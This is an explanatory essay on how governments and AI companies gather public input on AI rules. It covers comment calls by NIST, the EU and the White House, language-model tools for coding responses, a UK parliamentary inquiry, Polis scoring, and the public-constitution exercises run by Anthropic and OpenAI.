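More than 70 experts responded, according to NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. That is fewer than a quarter of NTIA's total, though a dense technical document on any subject would attract fewer people. The second draft, published in January 2025, added appendices on testing methods, chemical and biological misuse, and cybersecurity. The institute also clarified its use of marginal risk, adapted the advice for developers of open models, and added material for companies elsewhere in the supply chain. NIST lists no change to the document's structure. Adding an appendix to a complete draft is far easier than starting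 again.

Two respondents saw their advice reflected in the result. The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025) welcomed "several changes aligned with our earlier feedback", and The AI Alliance, a group of companies and universities that promotes open AI, announced that NIST had adopted many of its recommendations. Such claims may overstate a group's influence, because groups like to tell their supporters that they had an effect, and several may have asked for the same change. But anyone can compare two public drafts to see what changed, which is impossible when an agency goes straight from open questions to a final report.

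The second round of comments closed on 15 March 2025, and the guide still appears to be a draft. It had lost much of its political backing by the time comments closed. The institute wrote it under President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked five days after the second draft came out. A March 2026 update to *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models* (Werner, 2024) describes the guide as still active in August 2025, but this is weak evidence of progress.

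### Self-selection, and when it matters

People who answer a public call are self-selected, and they differ from the general public in ways that affect their answers. Aaronson found that most of those who identified themselves to NTIA had a direct stake in the subject, as computer scientists, engineers, artists or teachers, and that very few were consumers.

Most of NTIA's respondents seemed to support open models while worrying about the risks. In a 2023 YouGov online poll of 1,128 people that Aaronson cites, only 23% supported "open sourcing powerful AI models", 47% opposed it and 30% didn't know. The poll's wording probably made openness sound more dangerous than NTIA's questions did, so the two results are not strictly comparable. Even so, an official who counted NTIA's comments as votes could have concluded that the public wanted open models, although most people polled did not support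 them.

Getting more responses does not correct for self-selection. The 2025 call for comment on the US AI Action Plan drew 10,068 responses, but these also came from people who chose to write. To measure public opinion, a government needs a sample chosen to resemble the population.

Self-selected respondents can still serve the purpose of a call for comment, which is to find arguments and evidence. One person who spots an error is enough, even if everyone else missed it. NTIA, for example, wanted to know how long open models take to catch up with closed ones. The Center for AI Policy estimated about a year and a half, the health technology company Unlearn.AI estimated six months to a year, and Meta replied that no general estimate was possible. Averaging these answers would have been pointless. They were useful because they showed that nobody had a settled method, and NTIA recommended that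 the government assess the lag itself.

This reply defends calls only if the organisers treat the results accordingly, which they do not always do. The Australian Government wrote that individuals had sent over 20% of the submissions it received, "showing that citizens care about safe and responsible AI", but that share was little more than a hundred people in a country of about 26 million.

Self-selection also affects which arguments the drafter receives. If no nurse hears about a call on medical AI, the drafter may never learn of a fault that only nurses see, and could not tell from the comments that it was missing. An organiser who wants arguments therefore has to work out what kinds of knowledge are missing and approach people who have them, even if the sample need not be representative.

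### The Commission's calls in 2026

The European Commission's recent calls for comment mostly concern complete drafts about applying the AI Act. Mondaq's *EU Commission Opens Public Discusson On Draft Guidelines* explained that anyone with an interest, including members of the public, could comment until 23 June 2026 on the Commission's draft guidelines about which AI systems count as "high-risk". But to comment usefully, a member of the public would have had to follow distinctions between the Act's articles and annexes.

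The drafts on enforcement are even more technical. In November, the Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* requested better protection for outsiders who give the Commission information and equal treatment on time limits. The institute campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI and employs people to read such documents. Uuk, one of the response's two authors, also writes a newsletter that tells others about the Commission's calls.

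The AI Act requires certain organisations to assess how a high-risk system could affect people's fundamental rights before they use it. On 16 November 2026 the European Commission opened a call for comments on the draft questionnaire these organisations will have to fill in (*Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*). The draft comes with an explanatory notice, and anyone can respond through an online survey until 15 January 2027, a two-month window that includes the Christmas holidays.

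The Commission is also looking for organisations to try the questionnaire on one of their own systems, and gave them until 4 December to volunteer. If too many volunteer, it plans to choose a balanced mix of countries, uses and sizes of organisation. A trial can reveal problems that a written comment would miss, such as a question staff cannot answer because the system's supplier never gave them the information. Choosing among the volunteers also gives the Commission some control over self-selection.

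The European Network of National Human Rights Institutions (ENNHRI, 2025) had asked for "meaningful public consultation in the development of the template". The Commission consulted the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights while drafting, but most outsiders first saw a complete text whose structure follows a list in the Act. They can still comment on how a question is worded or what the notice should explain.

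The trial is open only to organisations that will have to carry out the assessment. A bank that finds the questionnaire takes its staff too long can tell the Commission directly, but a customer whose loan the bank's system refused would have to come across the online survey and know what to ask for.

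## How comments are read, weighed and answered

When a call for comment closes, officials may have thousands of submissions, ranging from a single angry sentence to a long legal brief. They have to turn these into a list of possible changes to the text and, if they intend to reply, a summary of what people wrote and how the comments were handled.

### From the inbox to a revised text

Staff usually start by removing duplicates. Some are accidental, such as a form submitted twice. Others are campaign letters, which an organisation writes and its supporters send in under their own names. Software can easily find identical letters, and it can find near-identical ones by measuring how much wording they share. Keeping one copy and recording how many people sent it shows the size of the campaign without making one argument look like thousands. Staff still need to read any sentences that supporters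 added, because these may describe something that happened to the sender.

The next step is coding, in which readers label each comment by topic and position. "Copyright" is a topic, and "developers should pay for the works they train on" is a position. Topic labels alone can mislead because they group people who want stricter copyright rules with people who want looser ones. To test the labels, two people can code the same sample separately and compare results. If they often disagree, the label definitions are probably too vague.

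Officials have to decide whether to count comments or judge the arguments in them. Judging the arguments usually suits a consultation better because respondents are self-selected, but it is harder for outsiders to check. Unless officials give their reasons for dropping an argument, the commenter can't tell whether they found it weak or inconvenient.

Someone must also turn the accepted points into wording. Commenters who supply a replacement sentence have an advantage because a hurried drafter can copy it in, and trade associations with lawyers are better placed to write one than most individuals. The last step is replying, and staff who have logged each request, the decision and the reason will already have written most of the reply. The Scottish Government's *Regulation and licensing of non-surgical cosmetic procedures*, for example, combines an analysis of comments, revised proposals and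 the next legislative steps.

Reading and coding comments takes a lot of staff time. The White House received 10,068 comments on its AI Action Plan in 2025. At an assumed six minutes each, one reader would need about 1,007 hours, or 25 forty-hour weeks, to read and code them. The plan came out less than 19 weeks after comments closed. Two readers could have finished in that time by splitting the comments, but not if both had to code every one. Six minutes is also too short for a detailed submission. If the 755 or so comments from organisations took half an hour each, the total would rise to about 1,309 hours.

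### What language models do with the comments

Governments have begun using language models for much of the coding, or sorting of responses by theme. Consult, a tool from the UK government's Incubator for AI, generates a list of themes for each consultation question, then matches each response to the themes that fit.

The tool's first live test used the Scottish consultation on cosmetic procedures, to which 2,075 individuals and 132 organisations had responded. Expert reviewers checked the themes the tool had assigned. According to the *Scot Gov NSCP Evaluation Report* (2026), the reviewers left the themes unchanged for 60% of responses, and the tool's F1 score was 0.76 out of 1.

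F1 combines two measures. Precision is the share of the tool's labels that the reviewers accepted, and recall is the share of the correct labels that the tool found. The formula is:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

A tool with precision and recall of 0.76 has the same F1 score, 0.76, as a tool with precision of 0.90 and recall of 0.66. The second tool seldom assigns a wrong theme but misses about a third of the right ones. In a consultation, missing a theme is usually the worse error, because officials can correct a wrong label when they read the comment but may never look for an objection that the tool failed to mark.

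The evaluators gave more weight to the ranking of themes from most to least common, which they described as the key driver of policy recommendations. This ranking was almost the same whether they used the tool's labels or the reviewers'. That is reassuring if officials want to count comments, but much less so if they want to find good arguments, since a tool could rank every common theme correctly and still miss the one comment that shows a proposal to be unworkable.

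The checking method may also have made Consult look more accurate than it was, because people who start from a suggested label may accept one they would not have chosen themselves, particularly when they work quickly. Digital Government Hub, an online library of public-sector technology projects, gives a median review time of 23 seconds per response. A stricter test would have reviewers code the responses without seeing the tool's labels. The Hub's summary of the evaluation also lists the detection of missing themes as an area to improve.

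The UK government nevertheless said it would soon use Consult on major consultations without officials reading every response. Officials would still check the themes and the sorting through a searchable dashboard. Not reading every response saves far more time than checking faster, but it removes the step in which reviewers corrected the errors in the Scottish test.

Canada used language models on a larger consultation about AI itself. In October 2025, the federal department for innovation and industry, ISED, asked the public 26 questions about the country's next AI strategy. According to ISED's *Engagements on Canada's Next AI Strategy* (2026), more than 11,300 participants gave over 64,600 answers, fewer than six each on average. Even at Consult's rate of 23 seconds per answer, checking them all would take over 400 hours.

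ISED used commercial survey software to pick out sentiment, keywords and topics. It also built its own system from four language models, including OpenAI's GPT-5 nano, Anthropic's Claude Haiku and Google's Gemini Flash, to clean the answers and sort them into themes and subthemes. Staff reviewed the work at several stages to ensure that the system put at least 90% of responses in the right category. But BetaKit's *Ottawa releases findings from AI task force and public consultation* points out that ISED did not disclose the prompts it gave the models or explain how it decided whether a classification had succeeded.

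Without that explanation, nobody can tell whether Canada's system was better than Consult. The 90% may refer to answers that received one acceptable label, whereas an F1 score also falls when a tool misses additional themes in the same answer. If 90% of answers were categorised correctly, about 6,460 could still be in the wrong category. Those errors would matter little if they were random, but a lot if they fell mostly on one group or kind of argument.

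ISED published the full data file, which allowed others to analyse the answers. BetaKit's *We ran the numbers on Canada’s AI consultation* counted keywords to measure how often people mentioned each topic, and concluded that the public was divided. This method is easier to reproduce than ISED's but cruder, because counting mentions of jobs doesn't show whether people expected AI to create or destroy them. When BetaKit asked how ISED had weighted its classification, the minister's office referred the reporters to the public summary and the data.

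Many objections concerned what happened before any model processed the comments. BetaKit's *Canada’s new AI strategy is off to a bad start* reports that over 150 people and organisations signed an open letter asking for more time, a fairer mix of members on the government's AI task force and a rewritten survey. Some of them later organised their own "People's Consultation on AI". Teresa Scassa noted in *Canada's AI Strategy Consultation* that the task force's reports did not come out until early February 2026, yet the public had received no extension.

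The Canadian law professor Michael Geist (2026) found the task force's reports candid and full of practical advice, but thought the government's summary left out much of this, played down the urgency and presented hard choices as a matter of balance. Grouping comments by theme makes it easy to lose detail and urgency in this way, whether a person or a model does the work. For example, a demand for a law within a year can be summarised as "participants stressed the importance of timely action", which is accurate but too vague to help a drafter.

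### How to tell whether a comment changed the text

Comments may have no effect even if every one is read accurately. Researchers can look for influence by comparing positions, tracing wording or asking the drafters, but each method can indicate influence where there was none.

Researchers can estimate influence by recording what each commenter asked for and checking how much of it the final text contains. This works on thousands of comments, but a match does not prove that the comment had any influence. The drafter may have planned the measure all along, or taken it from someone who argued for it in a private meeting. A group that asks only for what the government already wants will appear very powerful. The comparison can also miss influence, such as when a comment persuades officials to drop a clause before anyone outside government has seen it.

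Tracing wording means searching the final text for phrases that appeared in a comment. A long, unusual match is good evidence of copying but does not show who copied whom, because commenters often quote the government's own language and both sides may have borrowed from the same technical standard. If drafters accept an idea but put it in their own words, there is no match to find.

Drafters can explain why they made a change and may remember a comment that kept them from making a bad one. But people forget where they first came across an idea, and officials have an interest in showing that they listened. Colombia's science ministry, for example, credited the public with improving a roadmap whose structure and content had stayed the same.

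The evidence that a comment changed the text is strongest when the methods agree. Coincidence is unlikely if a commenter asks for something specific that the published draft lacks, the next version includes it, and the drafter's log gives the comment as the reason. This comparison requires a draft published before the consultation, which the US AI Action Plan did not have.

### The US AI Action Plan of 2025

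In January 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that aimed to remove barriers to American leadership in AI and called for an action plan within 180 days. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued a request for information on the plan on 6 February, took comments until 15 March and published them on 24 April. The 28-page plan followed on 23 July. It is advisory and has no legal force.

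Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025) analysed the comments for Harvard Kennedy School. *The People Have Spoken* came out in June, a month before the plan, so it compares the commenters with one another rather than with the final text. They read 45 submissions closely and used a language model to sort the full set by type of respondent and by view of AI. The model placed each comment in up to two of six categories, such as "accelerationist" for people who wanted fast development with little regulation.

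To check the method, the researchers compared OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo with Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. The two models agreed on the type of respondent about 99% of the time and on the respondent's view of AI about 85%. The researchers chose Gemini because it was cheaper, refined the instructions and corrected a few errors by hand. Agreement between models is weaker evidence than agreement with human coders, because both models can misclassify a comment in the same way.

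After these corrections, the researchers had 16 comments from "Big Tech", 249 from smaller technology companies and investors, and 9,318 from "civil society". They defined civil society broadly enough to include JPMorgan Chase, PepsiCo, trade associations and thousands of private individuals. They also instructed the model to label any comment stressing American leadership in global competition a "national security hawk", even if the writer mentioned managing risks. Different rules could have produced quite different totals from the same comments.

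They discarded another 485 comments as unserious, off-topic or too vague, including one that asked for data centres in Utah and one that called AI "a huckster scam". Neither comment would help a drafter much, but both writers had taken a side. If a government used the same filter before reporting public opinion, it would leave out some of the people with the simplest views.

Carvão and colleagues found that most technology companies wanted light regulation, and that several of the largest wanted federal rules to override state laws. Anthropic was an exception on safety, supporting mandatory tests for national security risks. Civil rights groups asked for legally enforceable audits and ways for people to seek redress. Carvão and colleagues call the responses "a representative snapshot of America's opinions on AI", but this ignores the fact that respondents chose to take part.

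Stephanie Forbes and Cobun Zweifel-Keegan compared the comments with the finished plan in work for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. They focused on the roughly 755 comments from organisations and looked for common requests. The table's last column gives a reason for caution in each case.

| Subject | What many organisations asked for | What the White House put in the plan | Reason for caution |
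|---|---|---|---|
| Education and training | More investment in AI skills | Tasks for the education and labour departments and the National Science Foundation | President Biden's order on AI had a similar aim |
| Data centres and energy | A stronger electricity grid | Grid investment, faster permits and looser environmental rules | The plan went further than the comments |
| NIST's AI Risk Management Framework | Keep it or build on it | Keep it, but remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change | The topic matches, but the position matches only in part |
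| Copyright | Guidance on the use of protected works in training | Nothing | Commenters disagreed about how strict the rules should be |
| Privacy | A national privacy law | No new protections | The plan contained no legislative priorities |
| High-risk uses of AI | Rules that depend on the level of risk | No such rules, but support for testing and evaluation | Testing meets part of the request |

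The IAPP describes requests as frequent or numerous without giving counts, so readers cannot check how common each one was. It lists the plan's treatment of state laws among the ideas that departed from the main themes of the comments. The plan told federal agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding certain funds. Carvão and colleagues show that OpenAI, Google and Meta had all asked the government to override state laws. That part of the plan therefore looks more like a response to the RFI when compared with the largest companies' comments than with those of all the organisations.

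Even the companies' request does not prove that they caused it. The White House had already backed an attempt in Congress to stop states from regulating AI, and the companies could press their case outside the RFI. It is also hard to establish what caused the apparent successes in the table.

Copyright offers the clearest evidence that the White House did not treat comments as votes. According to the IAPP, nearly all of the more than 9,000 individuals who wrote in were worried about it, yet the plan does not mention it. Their comments may still have had an effect. When Trump announced the plan, he said that copyright enforcement should not go so far that it held back innovation, and the plan leaves that out too. Objectors may have helped to keep it out, or officials may have wanted to avoid a dispute.

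### A parliamentary inquiry

Parliamentary committees often make it easier to see where a recommendation came from. In the UK, select committees of MPs take evidence in public, question witnesses and publish reports that the government is expected to answer. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee opened an inquiry into AI on 13 October 2026 and published its first report, on safety and security, on 18 November.

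The committee first heard from former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic who had left over safety concerns. It then put their evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, and later questioned the government's AI Security Institute and senior officials. The MPs could therefore test one witness's account against another's, which written comments rarely allow.

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) cites witnesses' answers by their question numbers in the transcript. For example, its statement that advanced AI is developing faster than people can manage its risks has a footnote to questions 6, 7, 13, 16 and 23. A reader can look up who gave those answers and decide whether they support the statement. The report also lists the witnesses and the published written evidence.

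Some recommendations can be traced to the testimony, so readers can see where they disagree with the reasoning. An OpenAI executive told the MPs that the company had scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't refuse enough", and offered this as proof that it took safety seriously, according to LBC's *OpenAI ‘not racing to the bottom’ on AI safety, MPs told*. But the committee heard that companies use different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether they have met them. It recommended a new regulator that could require independent checks of safety claims and delay or prohibit a model's release, according to Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*.

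Footnotes show which evidence the committee relied on, but not which evidence it rejected or why. The MPs also chose whom to question, and began without a general call for written evidence. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) said the MPs would issue narrower calls for particular parts of the work. An expert unknown to the committee had less chance of being heard in the five weeks before the first report than someone answering an ordinary public call.

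A committee also cannot make the government act. The committee asked for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session. Governments normally have two months to reply to such reports, according to the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), so a reply would be due in mid-January 2027. The government does not appear to have replied formally by the end of November 2026.

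The Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, spoke about the subject at the end of that month before the Liaison Committee, which is made up of select committee chairs. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he called for an international agreement that would include prompt reporting of incidents and independent checks on developers. The Business Committee had asked for both, but it wanted legal powers to compel companies, whereas Burnham asked them to be transparent and offered them the AI Security Institute's help with evaluations. He also referred to recent conversations with the institute and the heads of AI companies, so the overlap does not show that the Business Committee persuaded him.

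Even a favourable reply would not guarantee action. In January 2025 the government agreed, in reply to an earlier Commons report, that the UK needed legislation specific to AI. Society for Computers & Law's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025) reports that ministers said they would shortly consult on binding rules for the companies developing the most powerful models, and would give the AI Security Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, a basis in law. Almost two years later, the Business Committee found that the UK still had no legislative framework for the safety of advanced AI and that the institute still depended on companies' voluntary cooperation. The committee has said that it will track its recommendations and return to questions that ministers leave unanswered.

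## Panels and votes that ask a sample of the public

Panel organisers recruit a group, usually a few dozen to a thousand people, who together resemble the population in age, sex, income and region. Open calls draw responses only from people who choose to write in, which makes them a poor guide to public opinion. Recruiting a panel reduces this self-selection, but people can still turn the invitation down.

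Some panels only vote online. The most involved format is the citizens' assembly, in which randomly selected people meet several times, question specialists and agree on recommendations. DemocracyNext's *AI governance* cites an OECD count of almost 600 such assemblies by November 2021, on subjects from abortion to infrastructure.

### From an invitation to a text

The organisers recruit people either by drawing names at random or by paying a survey company to fill quotas. Some start with an open call and draw the panel from those who answer. Demos' *Keeping the human in the (Waves) loop* describes a trial of this kind on adult social care in the London borough of Camden. Over 1,200 residents answered an open question, and the organisers randomly selected 41 of them to reflect the borough's population. The panel may match the borough's makeup, but it includes only people who chose to answer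 a question about social care.

The right sample size depends on the purpose. In a simple random sample of 1,000 people, a percentage can easily be off by three points either way. With 41 people the margin is about 15 points, so a small panel can't reliably measure public opinion. It is useful for showing what people conclude after they have heard the evidence and argued about it.

Participants next receive a briefing, because people who have never thought about a subject need background before they can say anything useful. Whoever writes the briefing can bias the result. Participants then discuss the question, vote on it, or do both. Discussion lets people change their minds, but it is slow and a confident speaker can dominate. Voting treats everyone equally but doesn't show whether they understood the question.

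The organisers must then combine the answers, and the rule they choose determines whether a large group can outvote a small one. Finally, someone turns the result into wording for a policy or a set of instructions for a model, usually after the participants have finished taking part.

### How Polis scores a statement

Polis is an open-source voting tool that governments and AI companies have used. Participants see short statements, choose "agree", "disagree" or "pass", and can add statements for others to vote on. The software places people who vote alike close together on a map, then divides the map into opinion groups. It bases these groups only on votes, so people in the same group may differ in age, region and income.

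Ranking statements by total agreement would let the largest group win every time. The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus* explains the alternative. For each group, Polis estimates the chance that a randomly chosen member agrees with a statement, and then multiplies the estimates together:

score = product over all opinion groups of (1 + agree votes) ÷ (2 + all votes)

The added 1 and 2 give a statement with no votes a neutral estimate of one half and keep a few early votes from producing an extreme estimate. A "pass" counts as a vote, so it lowers the score as much as a disagreement does.

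Suppose that there are two opinion groups, one of 100 people and one of 40, and that everyone votes on three statements.

| Statement | Agree in the group of 100 | Agree in the group of 40 | Agreement overall | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 30 | 79% | 0.59 |
| B | 95 | 8 | 74% | 0.20 |
| C | 100 | 20 | 86% | 0.50 |

For statement A, the calculation is 81/102 × 31/42, or 0.794 × 0.738, which gives 0.59. For B, it is 96/102 × 9/42, or 0.941 × 0.214, which gives 0.20. Overall agreement with A and B differs by only five points, but A scores almost three times as high because both groups like it. Statement C has the most supporters but ranks below A because half of the smaller group did not agree with it.

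The rule protects a minority from statements it dislikes but gives it no way to get its own demands through. If the 40 want a safeguard that the 100 reject, a statement calling for it will also score badly. The surviving statements therefore tend to be ones hardly anyone would oppose.

Scores also depend on how the software draws the groups, as The Computational Democracy Project points out. If it had split the same 140 people so that both groups held the same mix of opinions on statement B, B would have scored about 0.53 without anyone changing a vote. Scores also depend on the number of groups, so 80% agreement in every group gives about 0.64 with two large groups but only 0.41 with four.

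### Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI

Anthropic trains its models partly with Constitutional AI, a method that uses a written list of principles, or "constitution", to guide the model's answers. In 2023 the company and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked a sample of Americans to help write such a list. Anthropic called the work "very preliminary" but thought it might be one of the first times that members of the public had collectively directed a language model's behaviour through online deliberation.

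For *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024), a survey company recruited 1,002 adults to match the US population by age, gender, income and geography, but its tools did not allow matching by race. The researchers screened out people who had neither read about generative AI nor discussed it with friends and family, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data. They thought the filter would do little harm, since 58% of Americans had heard of or used ChatGPT. But that leaves 42% who had not, and people who had avoided the subject may well have wanted different things from AI.

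The researchers wrote 21 "seed" statements as examples, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's existing constitution. Participants had to vote on at least 30 statements, or on all those available, before adding their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Moderators cut the list to 275 by removing duplicates, nonsense, offensive material and anything a constitution could not change. For example, they dropped "The AI should report illegal activity" because the model had no way to report anything.

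Polis found two opinion groups, of 708 and 386 people, which add up to more than the 1,002 people in the sample. The median score was 0.70, so most statements had broad support. To decide how many statements to keep, the researchers counted 95 separate ideas in Anthropic's constitution and took the 95 best-scoring ideas from the public. This put the cut-off at 0.723, which a statement reaches if about 85% of each group agrees. They kept the lists similar in length to compare the resulting models fairly, but this meant that the length of the company's own document determined which public ideas were included.

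They then merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions, so "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". About half of the concepts in the public list also appeared in Anthropic's. The public list put more weight on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities, and it more often described what a model should do than what it should avoid.

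To measure the effect, Huang and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The models did equally well on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics. The public model showed less social bias in all nine categories tested, with a comparatively large improvement on disability. The public had asked for impartiality, and the public model's answers to political survey questions were two to three percentage points less representative of Americans across the political spectrum, probably because it more often declined to give an opinion.

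Human raters saw little difference in helpfulness. A second rating showed a barely statistically significant difference, but the paper calls that rating "harmlessness" in one place and "harmfulness" in another, so it is hard to tell which model the raters found safer.

These tests show that changing the constitution affected the model, but not that the model followed the public's principles, as the researchers acknowledge. *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had yet investigated how closely a model trained this way follows any particular principle. The exercise also left the model to resolve conflicts between principles, which is much of the difficulty in writing rules.

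*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process involves a kind of majority rule. The scoring formula partly answers this objection because a united minority can block a statement, but people whose demands lack wide support still get nothing.

Anthropic kept its own list of principles rather than replacing it with the public's. Its model card for Claude 3, released in March 2024, reports that the company added one principle from this research, on respect for disability rights, to Claude's constitution. The effect on the product is traceable but small, given the 95 ideas.

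### OpenAI's panel on the Model Spec

The Model Spec is OpenAI's public document on how its models should behave. The company ran pilot studies with around 1,000 people while preparing the February 2025 version. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a larger process that it tried next.

About 1,000 people in 19 countries took part, roughly a third of them in the United States. All had to read English, though they could explain their choices in their own language. Each reviewed five to 20 invented requests to a chatbot, ranked four possible answers to each, and explained the ranking. OpenAI picked the requests and generated the answers. Participants did not read the Model Spec.

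To compare these rankings with the Spec, OpenAI had a language model rank the same answers according to the document. On average, participants agreed with the model's ranking about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty and fairness, and lower on political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of conspiracy theories. The 80% figure reflects one model's interpretation of an ambiguous document, and OpenAI warns that another model might interpret it differently. The figure would also be easier to assess alongside the rate at which participants agreed with one another.

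OpenAI looked for possible changes in two ways. In one, a language model studied the disagreements, drafted changes and tested whether they brought the rankings closer together. In the other, a researcher read the responses and proposed changes, and a language model checked whether participants' explanations supported them. The researcher noticed, for instance, that participants would want the chatbot to pick up an indirect sign of suicidal intent, which the automated method missed, but a researcher could not read the responses if a million people took part.

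OpenAI staff then reviewed the proposals against safety policy and practical limits. This account appears in OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a consultancy's summary of the work, and in LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025).

| What participants supported | What OpenAI decided | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Clearer permission for political content aimed at a broad audience | Adopted; the wording now covers any politician, party or campaign | The old text left room for interpretation |
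| More political content tailored to particular people or groups | Refused | Risk of large-scale, individualised political targeting |
| Erotica for consenting adults | Deferred, though OpenAI agreed with the aim | Safeguards needed more research and product work |

The change OpenAI adopted clarified an existing rule, while the one it refused would have changed the rule itself. When it published the results, OpenAI said it was less likely to adopt changes to its more fundamental rules. Its reason for refusing is serious, because a person ranking answers to a single request has no reason to think about the danger of millions of tailored messages. But OpenAI never went back to tell participants about that danger and ask them again, so nobody knows whether the public disagreed with the company about the risk or hadn't considered it. OpenAI also did not check its final proposals with participants.

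### What companies and governments have done since

OpenAI has continued to study the same material. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) contains about 15,000 criteria that participants wrote and rated across 986 requests. For a request about universal basic income, one criterion was to give arguments on both sides. A shorter version keeps up to four highly rated, compatible criteria per request, though its creators say it often reflects the dominant views in the group.

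The criteria were tested on 982 people, 297 of whom had not taken part before. Given two answers, people preferred the one that scored higher on the criteria a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The scores predicted the group's average ranking better, matching it in about three-quarters of comparisons, because averaging removes much of the disagreement between individuals.

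Anthropic published a much longer constitution for Claude in January 2026. The acknowledgements in *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) include colleagues and external reviewers but do not mention a public panel. The company has also begun a series of large opinion surveys. Anthropic (2026) reported that among nearly 52,000 Americans, 64% feared that AI would cause job losses and 48% ranked curing diseases among their top three hopes. Researchers can use a survey of that size to compare opinion between states, but drafters can't determine from a list of hopes and fears which safeguards to write.

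In 2026, the European Commission brought together about 150 randomly selected people from all 27 EU countries to discuss the resilience of democracy. They met three times over three months and made 23 recommendations, according to The Brussels Times' *EU citizens demand tougher safeguards for democracy*. AI was one of many topics, alongside social media, education and inequality. The Commission said the proposals would "inform" its work, which commits it to very little.

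Governments have also used the same tools on other subjects. Vietnam Investment Review's *Policy brief analyses 50 global AI citizen participation initiatives* (2026) reports that a 2024 Polis consultation by Finland's innovation agency, Sitra, attracted over 18,000 people. Polis can handle that many participants, but using it does not make the people who choose to take part a representative sample.

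Anthropic and OpenAI both asked their panels how a chatbot should talk to its users, but not which dangerous capabilities should stop a release, how much risk of a catastrophe would be acceptable, or whether to pause development. Those questions belong to the companies' safety frameworks, on which developers have mostly sought advice from specialists. Anthropic's moderators also removed statements that a constitution could not put into effect, so they would presumably have removed a demand that the company stop building larger models.

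### Should a panel decide how much risk is acceptable?

A capability threshold, the point at which a developer must add safeguards or hold a model back, combines a factual judgement with a moral one. Specialists might estimate, for example, that releasing a model would add a one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious biological attack. But a biologist has no more right than anyone else who could fall ill to decide whether faster medical research is worth that chance. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* makes the same distinction, describing assemblies as exceptionally well suited to judging how much risk society will bear, but not as a way to diagnose an urgent technical incident. It cites as a precedent the French citizens' convention on climate, which started from a long-term emissions target and worked out policies to meet it.

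Supporters of such assemblies also argue that existing decision-makers lack public trust. Rose (2026), in *Toward Representative AI Governance*, writes that Americans' confidence in the federal government and technology executives has fallen sharply. But Rose also cites a survey in which Americans trusted independent experts more than either to set limits on AI. This finding supports taking the decision away from companies, but it doesn't show that people would rather give it to a lay panel.

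The political scientist Hélène Landemore and Taiwan's former digital minister Audrey Tang want an assembly to help decide how fast AI should advance. In 2023, with Andrew Sorota, they argued for selecting citizens at random (*Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern*). In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower progress and promised independent evaluators the same kind of access as employees. Landemore and Tang (2026) reply in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* that evaluators the companies engage, applying risk thresholds the companies wrote, cannot reassure a rival company, let alone a rival government. They propose an assembly that reflects humanity's diversity and is independent of companies and governments.

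An assembly could supply limits that no company had written, though evaluators would still have to check whether anyone followed them. Its independence would be hard to secure. Recruiting ordinary people in China, for instance, would probably require the Chinese government's cooperation, even though the assembly is meant to help restrain that government. Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign for citizen deliberation in international AI governance, takes a more gradual approach. In July 2026 it published recommendations for including citizens in the United Nations' next Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

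Critics doubt that facts and values separate so neatly. Specialists disagree widely about how likely an AI catastrophe is, and a panel's view on pausing development will depend heavily on whom it believes. Its verdict may reflect which expert spoke well more than how much risk people tolerate. Organisers can reduce this problem by asking conditional questions, such as what the panel would accept if the chance of catastrophe were one in a hundred, or one in a million. The panel then sets the limits, and specialists judge which case applies. Specialists still hold a good deal of power, but anyone can see which part of the decision rests on their judgement.

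Panels are also slow. The EU panel needed three months to produce general recommendations. Noema's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* says a global citizens' assembly would be the right move if there were a few years to spare, but that there probably aren't. A panel could not rule on a model that a company wants to release next week, but it could set limits in advance for many releases if someone updated the questions as capabilities changed.

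A sponsor can also steer a panel without altering its votes, by choosing what it considers. Anthropic chose the seed statements and OpenAI chose the requests, so each fixed the range of subjects before anyone took part. A company consulting a panel on a threshold might ask which safeguards should accompany a release without offering the option of not releasing. It would help to have an independent organiser, let participants call their own witnesses, and publish the briefing before the panel meets.

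The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* questions the focus on temporary panels and suggests that researchers instead study the lasting publics that shape collective behaviour. The criticism matters in practice because a panel breaks up once it has reported. Its members have no staff to check a year later whether the sponsor acted on the report, whereas a trade union or campaign group might.

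The sponsor can ignore the answer in any case. *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance*, from the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, describes warnings from essays on the United States and Singapore that online participation can produce engagement without influence unless institutions commit to it. A company could make such a commitment without promising to obey the panel. Before recruiting anyone, it could promise to answer each recommendation in writing by a fixed date and to return any refusal, with reasons, to the same people for a second vote.

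## How the EU's code for general-purpose AI was drafted in stages

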